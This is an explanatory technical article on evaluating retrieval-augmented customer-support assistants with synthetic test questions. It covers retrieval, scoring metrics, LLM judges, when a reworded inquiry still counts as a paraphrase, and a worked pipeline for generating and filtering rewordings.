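# Testing retrieval-augmented customer assistants with paraphrased synthetic inquiries

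## How a customer-support assistant is tested with questions

A customer-support assistant is a program that answers customers' questions about a product or service in ordinary language. Many use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the program searches a knowledge base of the company's help articles, policies and other documents, and a language model then writes an answer from the retrieved passages. Companies often prefer this to training a model on their documents because the documents keep changing. *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) gives that reason for avoiding retraining. In a two-week trial on live traffic, the newest version of LinkedIn's assistant resolved 42.7% of product and technical conversations without passing the customer to a person, compared with 33.7% for the previous version.

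Developers test a customer-support assistant by asking it a set of questions and comparing its answers with known correct answers. The questions can come from real customers or from a language model, which either rewords real requests or makes up new ones from the help articles. When a model generates the questions, the assistant's score is based on wording that didn't come from customers.

### One request on its way through the assistant

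Suppose a customer of an invented company writes, "Got a new phone yesterday and now I can't log in, it keeps asking for a code I don't have." The company has an article called "Signing in without your authenticator device". It gives four steps: choose "Try another way" on the login page, enter a backup code, remove the old phone under security settings, and register the new one.

Before a customer writes anything, software splits every article into passages, usually called chunks, because a search matches short passages on one subject better than long articles on several. Chunk sizes vary a good deal. OpenAI's developer guide, *Retrieval*, gives a default of 800 tokens (words or pieces of words), with each chunk repeating 400 tokens of the one before so that a boundary is less likely to cut an instruction in two. Medrano, Verma and Chhabra (2026), at the computer maker Dell, used chunks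 of 512 tokens in *Scaling Retrieval Augmented Generation with RAG Fusion*. The software then stores the chunks in a searchable index.

The retriever is the part of the assistant that searches the index, and it can work in two ways. Keyword retrieval, most often with a formula called BM25, ranks chunks by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. This works badly for the locked-out customer, because "phone", "code" and "log in" probably occur in dozens of articles, and the message doesn't contain "authenticator", the word that would identify the right one. Dense retrieval compares meanings. A model turns the query and each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. OpenAI gives the example of the query "When did we go to the moon?" A sentence dating the first lunar landing to July 1969 shares no words with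 the query, so its keyword similarity is 0%, but its semantic similarity is 65%. A sentence about eating a moon cake has a keyword similarity of 40% and a semantic similarity of 28%.

Keyword search is still useful when a customer quotes an error number or a product name, so many assistants run both dense and keyword searches and merge the lists. A common method is reciprocal rank fusion, in which a chunk at rank r in a list receives 1/(c + r) points from that list, where c is a constant. With c = 60, a chunk that comes first in the dense list and eighth in the keyword list gets 1/61 + 1/68, or about 0.031. A chunk that comes first in the keyword list but is missing from the dense list gets only about 0.016.

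Next, a slower model called a reranker often reads the query together with each candidate chunk and reorders the candidates. Only the top few go to the language model. Medrano and colleagues pass it three, so if the chunk about authenticator devices ranks fourth, the model writes its answer without it.

The language model, or generator, receives the selected chunks, the customer's message and instructions. The instructions usually cover what to do if none of the chunks answers the question. In *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (2025), van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx worked with a commercial assistant from the software company Pegasystems and told the model to reject any question that the retrieved text could not answer. In *τ-Knowledge* (2026), a benchmark built around a fictional bank, the assistant has instructions to offer a transfer to a human agent when it cannot resolve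 the issue. Rules like these limit made-up answers, but they cannot make up for a missing article. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that without an authoritative document, their assistant can avoid a false answer but cannot produce a correct one.

A useful test has to distinguish the reasons a customer might stay locked out. Perhaps nobody wrote the article, the search missed it, or the cut-off removed it. The generator may also skip a step, or refuse to answer even though the retrieved text contained the answer.

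### What a test item contains

A test item has a question, a reference answer and, usually, a note of the source documents behind that answer. *WixQA* (Cohen, Burg and colleagues, 2025) contains several thousand such items from the support operation of the website builder Wix. In one item, similar to the invented lockout, a customer cannot access an old email address to change a password but has a recovery phone number on the account. The reference answer gives eleven steps for recovering the account with a text-message code and eleven more for changing the email address, and it names two articles. Of the 200 items with answers written by experts, 27% needed more than one article.

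A team can use the source document to score the search without looking at the answer. The usual measure is Hit@k, the share of questions for which a correct source appears among the first k results. At Dell, Medrano and colleagues found the right article among the first ten results for 59 of 115 questions, a Hit@10 of 51.3%. That article came first for only 35 questions, or 30.4%. Hit@k is a rough measure because any chunk from the right article counts as a hit, even if the step the customer needs is in a different chunk. An article that would have answered the question equally well also counts as a miss if nobody listed it as a correct source.

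Context recall is a more detailed measure of what the search retrieved. Ragas' *Context Recall*, part of the documentation for a widely used scoring toolkit, defines it as the number of claims in the reference answer that the retrieved text supports, divided by the total number of claims in that answer. If the retrieved chunks contain three of the four steps for the locked-out customer, context recall is 3/4 = 0.75.

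Ragas' *Faithfulness* metric is the share of claims in the answer that the retrieved text supports. If an answer makes five claims and one of them, such as that backup codes expire after 30 days, appears nowhere in the retrieved chunks, the answer scores 4/5 = 0.8. The metric does not use the reference answer, so if the search returned an article on forgotten passwords and the generator repeated it accurately, the answer would score 1.0 even though the customer would still be locked out.

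For that reason teams also measure answer correctness, which compares the answer with the reference. The version in Ragas' *Answer Correctness* counts the claims that both contain (TP), those only in the answer (FP) and those only in the reference (FN), and computes

F1 = TP / (TP + 0.5 × (FP + FN)).

An answer with three of the four steps and one claim that isn't in the reference gets 3 / (3 + 0.5 × 2) = 0.75. The toolkit then averages this with a score for similarity of meaning, using weights that the user can set. With a similarity of 0.95 and equal weights, the result is 0.85. A single score like this may not show what went wrong. Ragas' *Factual Correctness* also offers separate scores for precision (the share of the answer's claims that are in the reference) and recall (the share of the reference's claims that are in the answer). An answer that stopped after the backup code would have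 a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.5, and the customer could log in once but would need another backup code the next time.

### Who does the marking

When there are thousands of answers, another language model, known as an LLM judge, usually breaks them into claims and identifies which claims match. Cohen and colleagues gave their judge the customer's question, the expert's answer, the assistant's answer and a description of five grades, from a complete match to a poor one. They instructed it to ignore extra information unless that information would stop the customer from solving the problem.

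Judges make mistakes, and some are obvious. In an example from the Ragas documentation, the reference is "The Eiffel Tower is located in Paris" and the only retrieved sentence is "Paris is the capital of France". The documentation gives a context recall of 1.0, but by the toolkit's own definition it should be 0, since the retrieved sentence does not mention the tower.

The judge's setup strongly affects how often it agrees with people. Wang and colleagues compared their judge with human labels on 100 support chats and found 87% agreement when it scored groundedness (similar to faithfulness), relevance and completeness separately. With a single overall score, agreement fell to 67%. Even at 87%, the judge's scores differ from the human labels on about one chat in eight, which is enough to obscure a difference of a few points between two versions of an assistant. Microsoft's *Who evaluates the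 evaluators?*, a June 2026 post about its assistant-building product Copilot Studio, describes another check. The company's data scientists take good answers, damage some of them in known ways, and count how many damaged answers the judge catches and how many intact ones it accepts.

### Where the questions come from

Logged inquiries are questions that customers actually sent. *Frustratingly Easy Agentic RAG via Portable Skills* (2026), a case study of a tool for support staff, uses 132 of them. The 200 expert-answered questions from Wix are also logged inquiries.

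A team can also have a language model reword a logged inquiry and keep the inquiry's existing reference answer. The lockout message might become "I've switched handsets, and the login page wants a verification code that I have no way of getting." The original request is called the seed inquiry, and a set of these rewordings is called an inquiry-seeded set.

The remaining option, a document-generated set, needs no customers. The team gives the model a help article and asks for a question that the article answers, such as "How do I use a backup code to sign in without my authenticator device?" Cohen and colleagues made 6,221 question-and-answer pairs this way, one for each article in the Wix help centre. They also had a model condense real support chats into 200 short questions with answers. These are closer to rewordings, since each starts from something a customer wanted.

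People call both inquiry-seeded and document-generated sets "synthetic", which is confusing because most of the published evidence concerns document-generated sets and may not apply to inquiry-seeded ones. Some assistants also reword the customer's question to improve the search, a technique Medrano and colleagues tested. That rewording is part of the system under test and is separate from how the test questions were created.

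### Why teams use synthetic questions

The most obvious reason to test with synthetic questions is that an assistant has no customers before its launch. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *What is the best approach for generating synthetic data?*, recommend them for teams with too little traffic to study. Even after launch, developers may not be able to read the assistant's conversations. Microsoft notes that compliance rules or company policy often prevent this, and support logs are full of personal details. The 132 cases in *Frustratingly Easy Agentic RAG via Portable Skills* fall under such rules, so the paper reports only totals and pass rates, and its examples are made up.

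Another reason to use generated questions is that they need less manual review. For the 200 expert-answered Wix questions, three colleagues reviewed every draft answer and two senior experts then reviewed the whole set. For the 6,221 generated pairs, two experts checked a sample of 250 and judged over 90% of it correct and relevant, and the team made quick sanity checks on the rest. Van Elburg and colleagues add that manual labelling delays the introduction of new assistants.

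Some failures are too rare to appear in a modest sample of logs. A team worried about customers who have lost both their phone and their backup codes can generate fifty synthetic requests from them in an afternoon. Husain and Shankar endorse this use but warn that synthetic data cannot show how common a failure is in production.

These reasons do not apply equally to both kinds of synthetic set. Rewordings need real inquiries, so they cannot be used before launch, and they protect privacy only if the rewording removes the personal details. They do reduce labelling work, because one checked answer can serve several questions. Document-generated sets need only the articles, but they leave out questions that no article covers. Microsoft's *Create or modify a test set to evaluate your agent* warns that sets generated from an assistant's own knowledge sources are not good for finding gaps in its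 information. They are also poorly suited to testing whether the assistant hands over to a person when it should.

*The Coverage Illusion* (2026), a study of an assistant in live use, describes synthetic questions as the standard way of benchmarking retrieval-augmented systems, and Microsoft reports that most evaluation work on its platform relies mainly on generated data. In the well-documented Dell study, all 115 questions were generated from documents. Medrano and colleagues used them to test whether searching a second time with a reworded query was worthwhile. Hit@10 fell from 51.3% to 47.8% with the most cautious style of rewording, and they concluded that a second search was not worthwhile for most workloads. They also report that early versions of such assistants had often failed on short, vague queries, which they call common among real users. Their scores do not show whether the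 115 generated questions were short and vague in the same way.

In a synthetic test, therefore, each rewording must keep the customer's need, and the whole set must represent both what customers ask about and how they word it. "How do I get login codes by text message on my new phone?" resembles the lockout request but calls for a different article, so an assistant that answered it correctly would lose marks against the old reference answer. Even three hundred faultless rewordings of the lockout request would leave refunds untested. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) compared generated questions with students' own queries to a university chatbot and found that the search settings that scored best on the generated questions also had the largest gap on the students' queries.

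## When two customer inquiries ask the same thing

A reworded inquiry can use the seed inquiry's reference answer only if that answer still fits, so a team needs a rule for deciding when two inquiries ask the same thing.

Researchers usually define a paraphrase by its meaning. *Paraphrase Identification with Deep Learning* (2022), a review of the field, lists several versions of this definition, including a strict one in which each text implies the other and a looser one that accepts "approximate equivalence". Neither suits a customer assistant very well. Under the looser one, "How do I pause my subscription?" can pass as a paraphrase of "How do I cancel my subscription?", but a customer who gets the wrong instructions may lose the subscription. The strict one rejects "Hi, me again, how do I cancel?" as a paraphrase of "How do I cancel?" because only the first implies that the customer has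 written before, even though both need the same answer.

For testing, two inquiries are paraphrases if the same answer, drawn from the same knowledge base, would correctly and fully resolve both. Hamman, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards*, give the example of a bank customer who asks "How do I close my savings account?" or "What steps should I take to shut down my savings account?" These are paraphrases because the same instructions answer both.

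*A question-entailment approach to question answering*, a study of consumer health questions, says that one question entails another if every answer to the second also answers the first, at least in part. A test needs a stricter condition that holds in both directions. The reference answer must fully resolve the rewording, and a sufficient answer to the rewording must fully resolve the seed inquiry. Without the second requirement, a narrower request could pass as a paraphrase. For example, the four-step answer to the lockout request also tells a customer, in step three, how to remove an old phone from the account. If the rewording asks only about removing the phone, an assistant that correctly gives that one step will have a recall of 1/4 against the old reference.

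Meaning drift occurs when rewording an inquiry unintentionally changes the request, so that the reference answer carried over from the original inquiry no longer fits. Drift usually lowers the score, as with the rewording about login codes by text message, but it can raise the score if the assistant misreads the new question and gives the old answer.

### Which changes matter

The seed inquiry in the table is the lockout message, "Got a new phone yesterday and now I can't log in, it keeps asking for a code I don't have."

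| Change | Rewording | Is it a paraphrase? |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | "Good morning. I replaced my phone yesterday and cannot log in, as I do not have the code. Could you assist?" | Yes |
| Misspelling | "new fone yesterday, cant log in, wants a code i dont hav" | Yes |
| Added complaint | "New phone, can't log in, no code. Ridiculous, I pay you every month." | Yes |
| Narrower request | "How do I take my old phone off my account?" | No, it needs one step of the four |
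| Broader request | "What can I do if I can't log in?" | No, it also covers forgotten passwords and blocked accounts |
| Different need in similar words | "Got a new phone yesterday and now I can't log in, it keeps asking for a password I don't have." | No, it needs the article on passwords |

The first three rows have exceptions. A typo in an error number can turn it into the number of a different error. A complaint may contain a new request, such as a demand for a refund. It may also contain a new fact, such as "I've used up all my backup codes", which makes the second step of the answer useless. A change of tone matters if the company transfers angry customers to a person.

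General-purpose prompts for checking paraphrases can use the wrong criteria for customer support. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), a study of how reliably language models answer reworded questions, uses a prompt that instructs the model to check paraphrases for added or removed constraints and for changes of sentiment. Support teams need the check on constraints, but the check on sentiment would reject the angry version of the lockout message, which most teams would want in their test.

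### Some hard cases

"Cancel my order" and "return my order" are not paraphrases if the knowledge base treats them separately, even though both lead to a refund and shoppers use the words loosely. At many shops, a customer can cancel only before the parcel leaves, while a return needs a label and has a deadline. But if the seed inquiry is "I want to cancel my order, it came this morning", the right answer is the returns procedure, so a paraphrase can use "return" instead of "cancel".

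A rewording that drops the customer's country or plan is harder to judge, because whether it still asks the same thing depends on more than the two messages. Suppose the seed asks how long a customer in Germany has to return a pair of shoes. If the shop allows 30 days everywhere, dropping "Germany" makes no difference. If the shop later introduces a 14-day limit for some countries, the two versions are no longer paraphrases, so teams need to recheck their paraphrases whenever someone edits the articles. *The partition semantics of questions, syntactically*, a work on the theory of questions, makes the general point that equivalence depends on what the asker and the answerer both already know. For a support assistant, this shared knowledge may include the account record. An assistant that can look up the customer's country doesn't need it in the message, provided the test supplies the same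 record.

Shortening a message can be harmless. One of the health questions came from a 75-year-old who had had ringing in the ears since their mid-fifties and wanted the latest news on it. The study matched this to "What is the latest research on Tinnitus?", and any answer to the short question fully answers the long one. But a customer might write that she sent back some boots two weeks ago, has the tracking receipt and still hasn't had her money. She might well have typed "Refund?" instead, but that isn't a paraphrase of the long message, because it could also mean "How do I get a refund?" or "Am I entitled to one?" It could still go into the test set with its own reference answer, probably a question about what she wants to know.

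Some seed inquiries are vague. If a customer writes "It's not working", a good assistant asks which product she means and what happens when she tries to use it. That clarifying question is the reference answer, so a paraphrase has to be vague enough that the assistant still needs to ask it. "Something's broken" meets this requirement. If the paraphrase were "The app closes as soon as I open it", an assistant that replied with the correct fix would fail for not asking a question.

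### Checking with a similarity score

The cheapest check is to compute embeddings for the seed and the rewording and accept every pair above a similarity threshold. The best evidence on how this works comes from semantic caches, which save money by storing a model's answers and reusing one when a new question is close enough to an old one. A team that reuses the seed's reference answer for a rewording makes much the same assumption, that similar questions have the same answer.

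Xin and Abouelseoud (2026), in *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching*, measured how often a semantic cache reuses a wrong answer. On 150,000 short web searches, with a similarity threshold of 0.80, the cache reused an answer for 85.6% of searches. By the dataset's labels, two in five of those answers were wrong, affecting 34.3% of all searches. At 0.99, the cache reused an answer for only 10.9% of searches and was wrong for 1.4% of all searches. With longer chatbot questions, the error rate at 0.80 was lower, at 11.4%.

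The errors at the top of the scale are overstated. The labels count a reused answer as wrong whenever the two questions belong to different groups, and some groups differ only in word order, such as "citi double cash credit card login" and "citi double cash login credit card". After a blind check by one annotator, Xin and Abouelseoud estimated that between 81% and 88% of the answers labeled as errors above 0.97 were fine to reuse, depending on the dataset. A very strict threshold is safer than the labeled errors imply, but it would mostly give a test builder near-copies of the seed, which hardly test how the assistant handles different wording.

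A looser threshold lets through requests that need other answers. In *Conversational Query Engine for Mixed-Modality Heterogeneous Enterprise Data Sources* (2026), Rathore, Kumar and colleagues at PayPal found that business queries differing only in period, direction or purpose, such as "revenue growth" and "revenue decline", often had a similarity above 0.95. Their test had 200 queries, of which 54 were true paraphrases and 146 needed a different answer. All 146 passed the similarity threshold, while 7 of the 54 paraphrases failed it. The team chose the 146 to be difficult, so these proportions don't describe ordinary traffic, but they show that a true paraphrase can score lower than a different question.

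When that happens, adjusting the threshold cannot help. *Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026), a paper on attacks against semantic caches, gives the reason. Let s be the seed, p a fair paraphrase and d a different request, and let E(x) be the embedding of x. If

cos(E(s), E(d)) ≥ cos(E(s), E(p)),

where cos measures how close two embeddings are, then every threshold that accepts p also accepts d. Such cases are common because an extra condition can change the required answer while hardly moving the embedding. "How do I export my data?" and "How do I export my data on the free plan?" are probably very close, even if the free plan has no export.

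Rathore and colleagues added separate checks for the things a query names (such as a region or period), its purpose, whether it is positive or negative, and whether the stored answer is out of date. With these checks, the cache reused no wrong answers on the 200 queries, though it still missed the seven paraphrases. Xin and Abouelseoud had less success with a simpler rule that refused any match in which the main verbs differed. This rule separates "pause" from "cancel" but not "convert audio to video" from "convert video to audio". It did not make the remaining pairs easier to judge on any of their three datasets.

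They also looked at support messages customers had sent to Amazon and Comcast on Twitter. Among pairs of messages with middling to high similarity, only about 1% at Amazon and 1% to 5% at Comcast had received near-identical replies. These figures must undercount the reusable answers, since two agents can give the same advice in different words. Even so, they are a reason to be cautious about applying a threshold to real support traffic.

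### Checking against the answer

Entailment in both directions is a stricter test than similarity. Usually, a model checks whether each text follows from the other, and the pair passes only if both do. This rejects too many pairs of customer messages. The 75-year-old's message mentions an age and the short question about tinnitus doesn't, so the pair would fail even though the answer is the same. The model also can't account for a shop's return period differing by country unless someone gives it the policy.

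A more direct check is to give a model the rewording, the reference answer and the source article, and ask whether a customer who received that answer would need anything else. This follows the definition closely, but the model can still be wrong. Xin and Abouelseoud tested a small model that scores how well an answer suits a question. On web searches, it did worse than plain similarity. In the top 5% of borderline cases ranked by each method, the reused answer was right 67.5% of the time for the model and 73.2% for similarity. Training the model on labelled pairs from the same source improved it on all three public datasets and on the Amazon messages, but made it worse on the Comcast messages, apparently because the share of reusable answers had risen since the training period.

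A large language model's verdicts also differed from a human annotator's on many borderline pairs, matching on only 53% of them, or 71% when the choice was reduced to yes or no. One difficulty is that many pairs have no clear yes-or-no answer. The annotator judged the old answer "partly" reusable for 44 of 150 pairs. For a test item, "partly" should count as a failure, because the definition requires the answer to resolve the request fully.

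Teams can also discard doubtful rewordings before scoring. *The Wording Effect* (2026), which tests models on reworded benchmark questions, does this and keeps an average of 20.2 versions of each problem. The number ranges from 3 to 92, so a plain average over all versions would give some problems about thirty times the weight of others. The questions come from mathematics and general-knowledge benchmarks, where the right answer is often a number or a letter. A validating model has more chances to make a mistake when the right answer is a support reply with four steps.

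Teams still measure other checks against human review, but reviewers need to see the answer. The Quora dataset in the caching study had no real answers, and the annotator marked 15 of the 50 sampled pairs "cannot tell". Reviewers of support inquiries also need the current policy, since someone who doesn't know about the 14-day limit will accept the version without the country. Measuring how often people disagree takes more than one reviewer. The caching study had only one, who worked mainly from Chinese translations, so its 53% may partly reflect that person's habits.

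### Paraphrases written with and without the answer

These checks all come after the rewording. Hamman and colleagues, at the University of Maryland and the bank Capital One, tried to prevent changes in meaning during the rewording by showing the answer to the model that wrote the paraphrases. In early trials without the answer, they had noticed that some paraphrases changed the question slightly. For example, "What nationality was Person X?", with the answer "American", became "What was the ethnic background of Person X?"

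They then compared the two methods on HotpotQA, a public set of factual questions with short answers. A large model, Llama 3.1 70B, wrote the paraphrases. It received the benchmark's reference answer, known as the gold answer, in only one of the two conditions, where every paraphrase had to have exactly that answer. A retrieval-augmented assistant with a smaller Llama model as its generator then answered the questions from Wikipedia.

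| Questions | Exact match | Word overlap (F1) | Relaxed match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 37.0 | 44.1 | 42.0 |
| Paraphrases written with the gold answer | 36.4 | 43.5 | 42.4 |
| Paraphrases written without it | 27.4 | 36.1 | 35.4 |

Exact match is the percentage of responses identical to the gold answer, and relaxed match is the percentage that contain it. Hamman and colleagues conclude that many of the paraphrases written without the answer had changed in meaning.

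The example about ethnic background is certainly drift, but the scores have another possible explanation. A model that can see the answer "American" may choose words that lead the assistant towards it, such as "Which country was Person X a citizen of?" The question still means the same and doesn't contain the answer, but it may be easier to search for and may make a one-word reply more likely. Hamman and colleagues saw no gold answers leak into the paraphrases, but this doesn't rule out subtler hints. (Wording borrowed from the answer is a larger problem in document-generated sets.) The paraphrases written without the answer could therefore have kept the original meaning and scored lower because they were harder. *Hallucination-R1* (2026), a study of how rewording affects factual accuracy, found that rewording a question without changing its meaning can turn a model's right answer into a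 wrong one, so a lower score does not prove that the meaning changed.

When the paraphrases were written without the gold answer, exact match was 9.0 points lower than when they were written with it, but relaxed match was only 7.0 points lower. About two points of the exact-match difference therefore come from responses that contained the gold answer along with other words, which drift is unlikely to have caused. Including the gold answer when writing paraphrases may also have helped the search, though the evidence is weak. Exact match on those paraphrases fell from 36.4 to 33.7 when the assistant used documents retrieved for the original questions, so the paraphrases had apparently retrieved slightly better documents. The same pattern appeared with a second generator on HotpotQA, but the first generator produced the opposite pattern on the other three short-answer datasets.

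However, the paraphrases written with the answer in view scored no better than the originals. If seeing the answer had led to much easier paraphrases, they would probably have scored higher, unless the drop in score that rewording usually causes offset the gain.

Paraphrases written without the answer do not always drift. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that drift was rare in an audit of 400 such paraphrases. But the audit compared the numbers in each pair, so it would have missed a change from "nationality" to "ethnic background". Hamman and colleagues themselves left the answer out for questions with long answers and report no such problem. Accuracy on those questions, as graded by a language model, fell by only two or three points. Support answers are more like these long answers than like a one-word answer such as "American", but a grader that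 accepts many different answers may also miss drift.

A human check could separate the two explanations, but the paper does not report one. Reviewers would see shuffled paraphrases from both conditions, without knowing which condition each came from, and judge whether the gold answer was still correct and complete for each one. The researchers would then compare scores only on questions for which both conditions had an approved paraphrase. If drift caused the fall, the 9-point gap should nearly disappear. If the gap remained, the two conditions would differ in difficulty, and paraphrases written by people who hadn't seen the answer would show which set was closer to normal difficulty.

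The share of paraphrases that reviewers rejected would also be informative. Drift alone could lower exact match from 36.4 to 27.4 only if about a quarter of the paraphrases written without the answer had drifted, assuming that drifted questions always score zero and that drift affects easy and hard questions equally. If reviewers found that only 5% had drifted, drift would explain less than 2 points of the 9-point drop.

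Even before that result is known, a team building a support test can have the model write the rewordings without giving it the reference answer, then discard any that the answer no longer fits.

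## How synthetic inquiries are produced

To make an inquiry-seeded set, the team has to choose real inquiries, remove personal details from them, generate rewordings, and discard the bad ones. People should then review a sample. A document-generated set takes less work because the model writes both the question and the answer from a help article.

### From a logged message to a test item

Suppose a furniture shop finds this message in its logs: "Hi, Marta Lindqvist here, order 48213. I ordered the grey sofa cover and you sent blue. Do I have to pay postage to send it back? I just want the grey one." The reference answer, based on the shop's policy, is that she should choose "Wrong item" on the order page, print a prepaid label and post the cover within 30 days of delivery. The shop will then send the right one free of charge.

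The shop first sorts its logged inquiries by topic and draws seed inquiries from each topic. If 6% of inquiries concern wrong items, about 12 of 200 seeds should too. If the shop wants extra seeds on a rare but expensive problem, it needs to record that problem's real share of the logged inquiries so it can weight the results later.

Rules for choosing seed inquiries may also distort the set. Katerenchuk, Duboue and colleagues (2026) describe a language model for banking assistants in *FinRAG-12B*. For part of its training data, they used real questions only if these contained no personal data and had appeared more than a set number of times. These criteria protect customers well, but they would exclude Marta's message, because nobody else is likely to send it word for word. A test built only from recurring questions would probably consist of short ones.

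The shop then removes personal data by deleting Marta's name and replacing the order number with an invented one in the same format. It avoids the simpler option of a placeholder such as "[ORDER NUMBER]" because the model might copy it into the rewordings, and customers don't write placeholders. If the assistant can look up orders, the test also needs an invented order record to match the new number.

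The shop then decides what to vary. Useful dimensions for customer messages include:

- channel (live chat, email or the search box on the help page)
- length
- expertise
- mood
- completeness, meaning how many of the relevant details the customer gives at the start
- spelling
- language

Three channels, three moods and two settings for each of the other five give 3 × 3 × 2⁵ = 288 combinations. That is more versions than any one question needs, and some combinations rarely occur, such as a long, angry letter typed into a search box. The shop could draw five combinations for each seed, roughly in the proportions it sees in its logs.

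Each combination gets its own prompt. For a short chat message, it might be:

```
Here is a message from a customer of an online furniture shop:
"Hi, order 70155. I ordered the grey sofa cover and you sent blue.
Do I have to pay postage to send it back? I just want the grey one."
```

Rewrite it as a customer might type it in a live chat on a phone:
under 20 words, casual, a little impatient.
Keep every fact that could change the answer. Do not add facts or
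requests, and do not make the request broader or narrower.
Do not reply to the message. Output only the rewritten message.
```

The prompt leaves out the reference answer so that its wording can't influence the paraphrase. It also tells the model not to reply to the inquiry, because models sometimes do. In *ChatGPT to Replace Crowdsourcing of Paraphrases for Intent Classification*, Cegin, Simko and Brusilovsky (2023) gave the open model Falcon-40B the question "When is the bank open" to paraphrase, and one of its outputs was "Which bank do you mean?" Newer models probably do this less often, but including the instruction has no drawback.

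A setting called temperature controls how random a language model's output is. Alaofi, Ferro and colleagues (2025), in *Demographically-Inspired Query Variants Using an LLM*, used GPT-4 to generate about 7,000 rewordings of 129 web searches. They set the temperature to 1 because at lower values the rewordings varied much less and the model often got stuck repeating itself. GPT-4 didn't always follow simple instructions. When they asked for misspellings, an automatic check found a suitable one in only 80% of the outputs. A short program that swaps or drops letters would be more reliable, though its typos may not be the ones people make.

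After generation, the shop removes blank lines, duplicates and near-duplicates. Cegin and colleagues collected 5,850 paraphrases from ChatGPT with a plain request, and 610 of them were exact duplicates. To catch near-duplicates, the shop can divide the number of distinct words that two messages share by the number of distinct words in the two combined. "Do I have to pay postage to send it back?" and "Do I have to pay the postage to send it back?" share nine of ten distinct words, so they score 0.9. Removing near-duplicates makes the set less realistic in one respect, since customers do send near-identical messages, but the shop avoids running and marking almost the same test twice.

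The shop then checks that each remaining version still fits the reference answer, and attaches that answer and its source article to those that pass. A Spanish version also needs a Spanish answer, or a judge that can compare answers across languages.

Finally, people review a sample. Alaofi and colleagues had two paid annotators check 10% of the rewordings for most kinds of change, and counted a pair as having the same meaning only if both agreed. Their prompts described different kinds of searcher. The annotators accepted 97% of the rewordings written for voice search and 92% of those for mobile phones, but only 72% of those written as a domain expert and 67% of those written as a child. These percentages are rough because each is based on about 40 pairs, but the differences are a good reason to sample from every setting. A single random sample could easily contain only two or three messages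 from the setting where meaning changes most often.

Some teams look for real paraphrases in their logs before generating any. *Iterate Until Retrieved*, a 2026 paper on correcting the answers of business assistants, searched five months of queries from each client company for close matches to selected questions and found 110. It also had a model write three new versions of each question, using vocabulary the model had collected from the company's documents. This should produce the right product names, but it may introduce terms that customers don't know.

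### Eight versions of one message

Here are eight versions that a model might produce for the sofa cover, all invented for this example.

| Setting | Generated version | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Live chat, short, impatient | "got a blue sofa cover, ordered grey. do i pay postage to swap it??" | Keep. The same answer resolves it. |
| Email, formal, angry | "I ordered a grey sofa cover and received a blue one. As this is your error, I do not expect to pay for the return. Please send the grey cover." | Keep. Only the tone has changed. |
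| Search box, keywords | "return sofa cover postage" | Reject. The shop's mistake has disappeared, and customers who simply change their minds pay their own postage. |
| Live chat, misspelled | "u sent blue sofa cuver i orderd grey, do i pay postge to send bak? just want the grey 1" | Keep. The errors don't hide any of the facts. |
| Email, expert | "Please authorise an RMA with a prepaid label for the mis-shipped SKU and dispatch the correct variant." | Reject. The need is the same, but hardly anyone buying a sofa cover would write this, and "prepaid label" is part of the answer. |
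| Email, long, worried | "I've been away, so the blue cover you sent has been in its box for two months. I ordered grey. Can I still swap it, and who pays the postage?" | Reject. The customer has now missed the 30-day limit. |
| Live chat, few details | "you sent the wrong colour sofa cover, what do i do" | Keep after human review. The customer doesn't mention postage, but a complete answer would include the prepaid label. |
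| Email, neutral | "Hi, order 70155. I ordered a grey sofa cover and you sent blue. Do I have to pay the postage to send it back? I just want the grey one." | Reject. It is almost identical to the seed. |

A general rule about adding details would not lead to the same decisions. *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (2026), a study of how AI systems recommend products, distinguishes cosmetic rewordings from ones that add constraints. Changing "best CRM" (software for keeping track of customers) to "top CRM" is cosmetic, while naming a region or a type of buyer adds a constraint. The distinction matters for recommendations because a different buyer may need a different product. In the shop's test, a customer could mention that the cover is for a two-seater without changing the answer, but mentioning the two-month delay changes it completely.

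Rejections also change the mix of messages. After these decisions, the example has no search-box version, even if a fifth of the shop's real inquiries come through the search box. The shop should count rejections by setting and try again where there are gaps, which might produce "sent wrong colour sofa cover return postage". If no candidate for a question passes the checks, the team can put the original question back in the test, as *Say It Another Way* (Chataigner, Ma and colleagues, 2025) did. In a support test, this would be misleading unless the team labelled those items, because unchanged messages would count as successful rewordings.

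### Questions written from documents

Cohen and colleagues generated a set of questions and answers from Wix's help-centre articles, using a different prompt for each of the three kinds of article. For articles about features that Wix lacked, they told GPT-4o to find the missing feature, write a plausible question about whether Wix supported it, and answer in the article's exact wording where possible.

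These articles made up 32% of the help centre. Each article produced one question, so nearly 2,000 of the 6,221 questions must have come from them, regardless of how often customers ask about missing features. The proportion of questions on each topic in a document-generated set depends on how the company has divided its articles, unless the team deliberately changes it, whereas the proportions in an inquiry-seeded set can come from the logs.

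Teams usually filter the generated pairs. NVIDIA's *Evaluating and Enhancing RAG Pipeline Performance Using Synthetic Data* describes a tool that uses an embedding model to filter questions by difficulty and a separate check that the source document supports the answer. Some filters can inflate the results of a search test. *Generating Diverse Q&A Benchmarks for RAG Evaluation with DataMorgana* (Filice, Karnin and colleagues, 2025) mentions two earlier systems, Prompagator and ARES, that keep a question only if a search for it ranks the source document first. This removes badly written questions, but also good questions that the search fails on. If a team filtered with the same retriever it was testing, Hit@1 would be 100% however good or bad the retriever was.

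A model given only an article and a request for a question tends to write full, careful sentences. One remedy is to rewrite the question in a customer's style. In an example from Katerenchuk and colleagues, "What is the minimum credit score required for mortgage approval?" becomes "min credit score for mortgage". They made 16,773 training examples from the financial reports that companies file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. A model wrote questions at four levels of difficulty, rewrote them to resemble real queries, and answered them with citations. The researchers added three to seven irrelevant passages to each example to teach the banking model to find the relevant one.

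In this process, the model answered the original question and attached the answer to the rewritten one. This avoids confusion when the short version is ambiguous, but the answer may not fit the rewritten question. If "How long do I have to return a mattress bought in the sale?" became "mattress return period", an answer about sale items would be wrong for most people who typed the short version. Rewritten document questions therefore need the same equivalence check as rewordings of real inquiries.

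### Ways of steering the style

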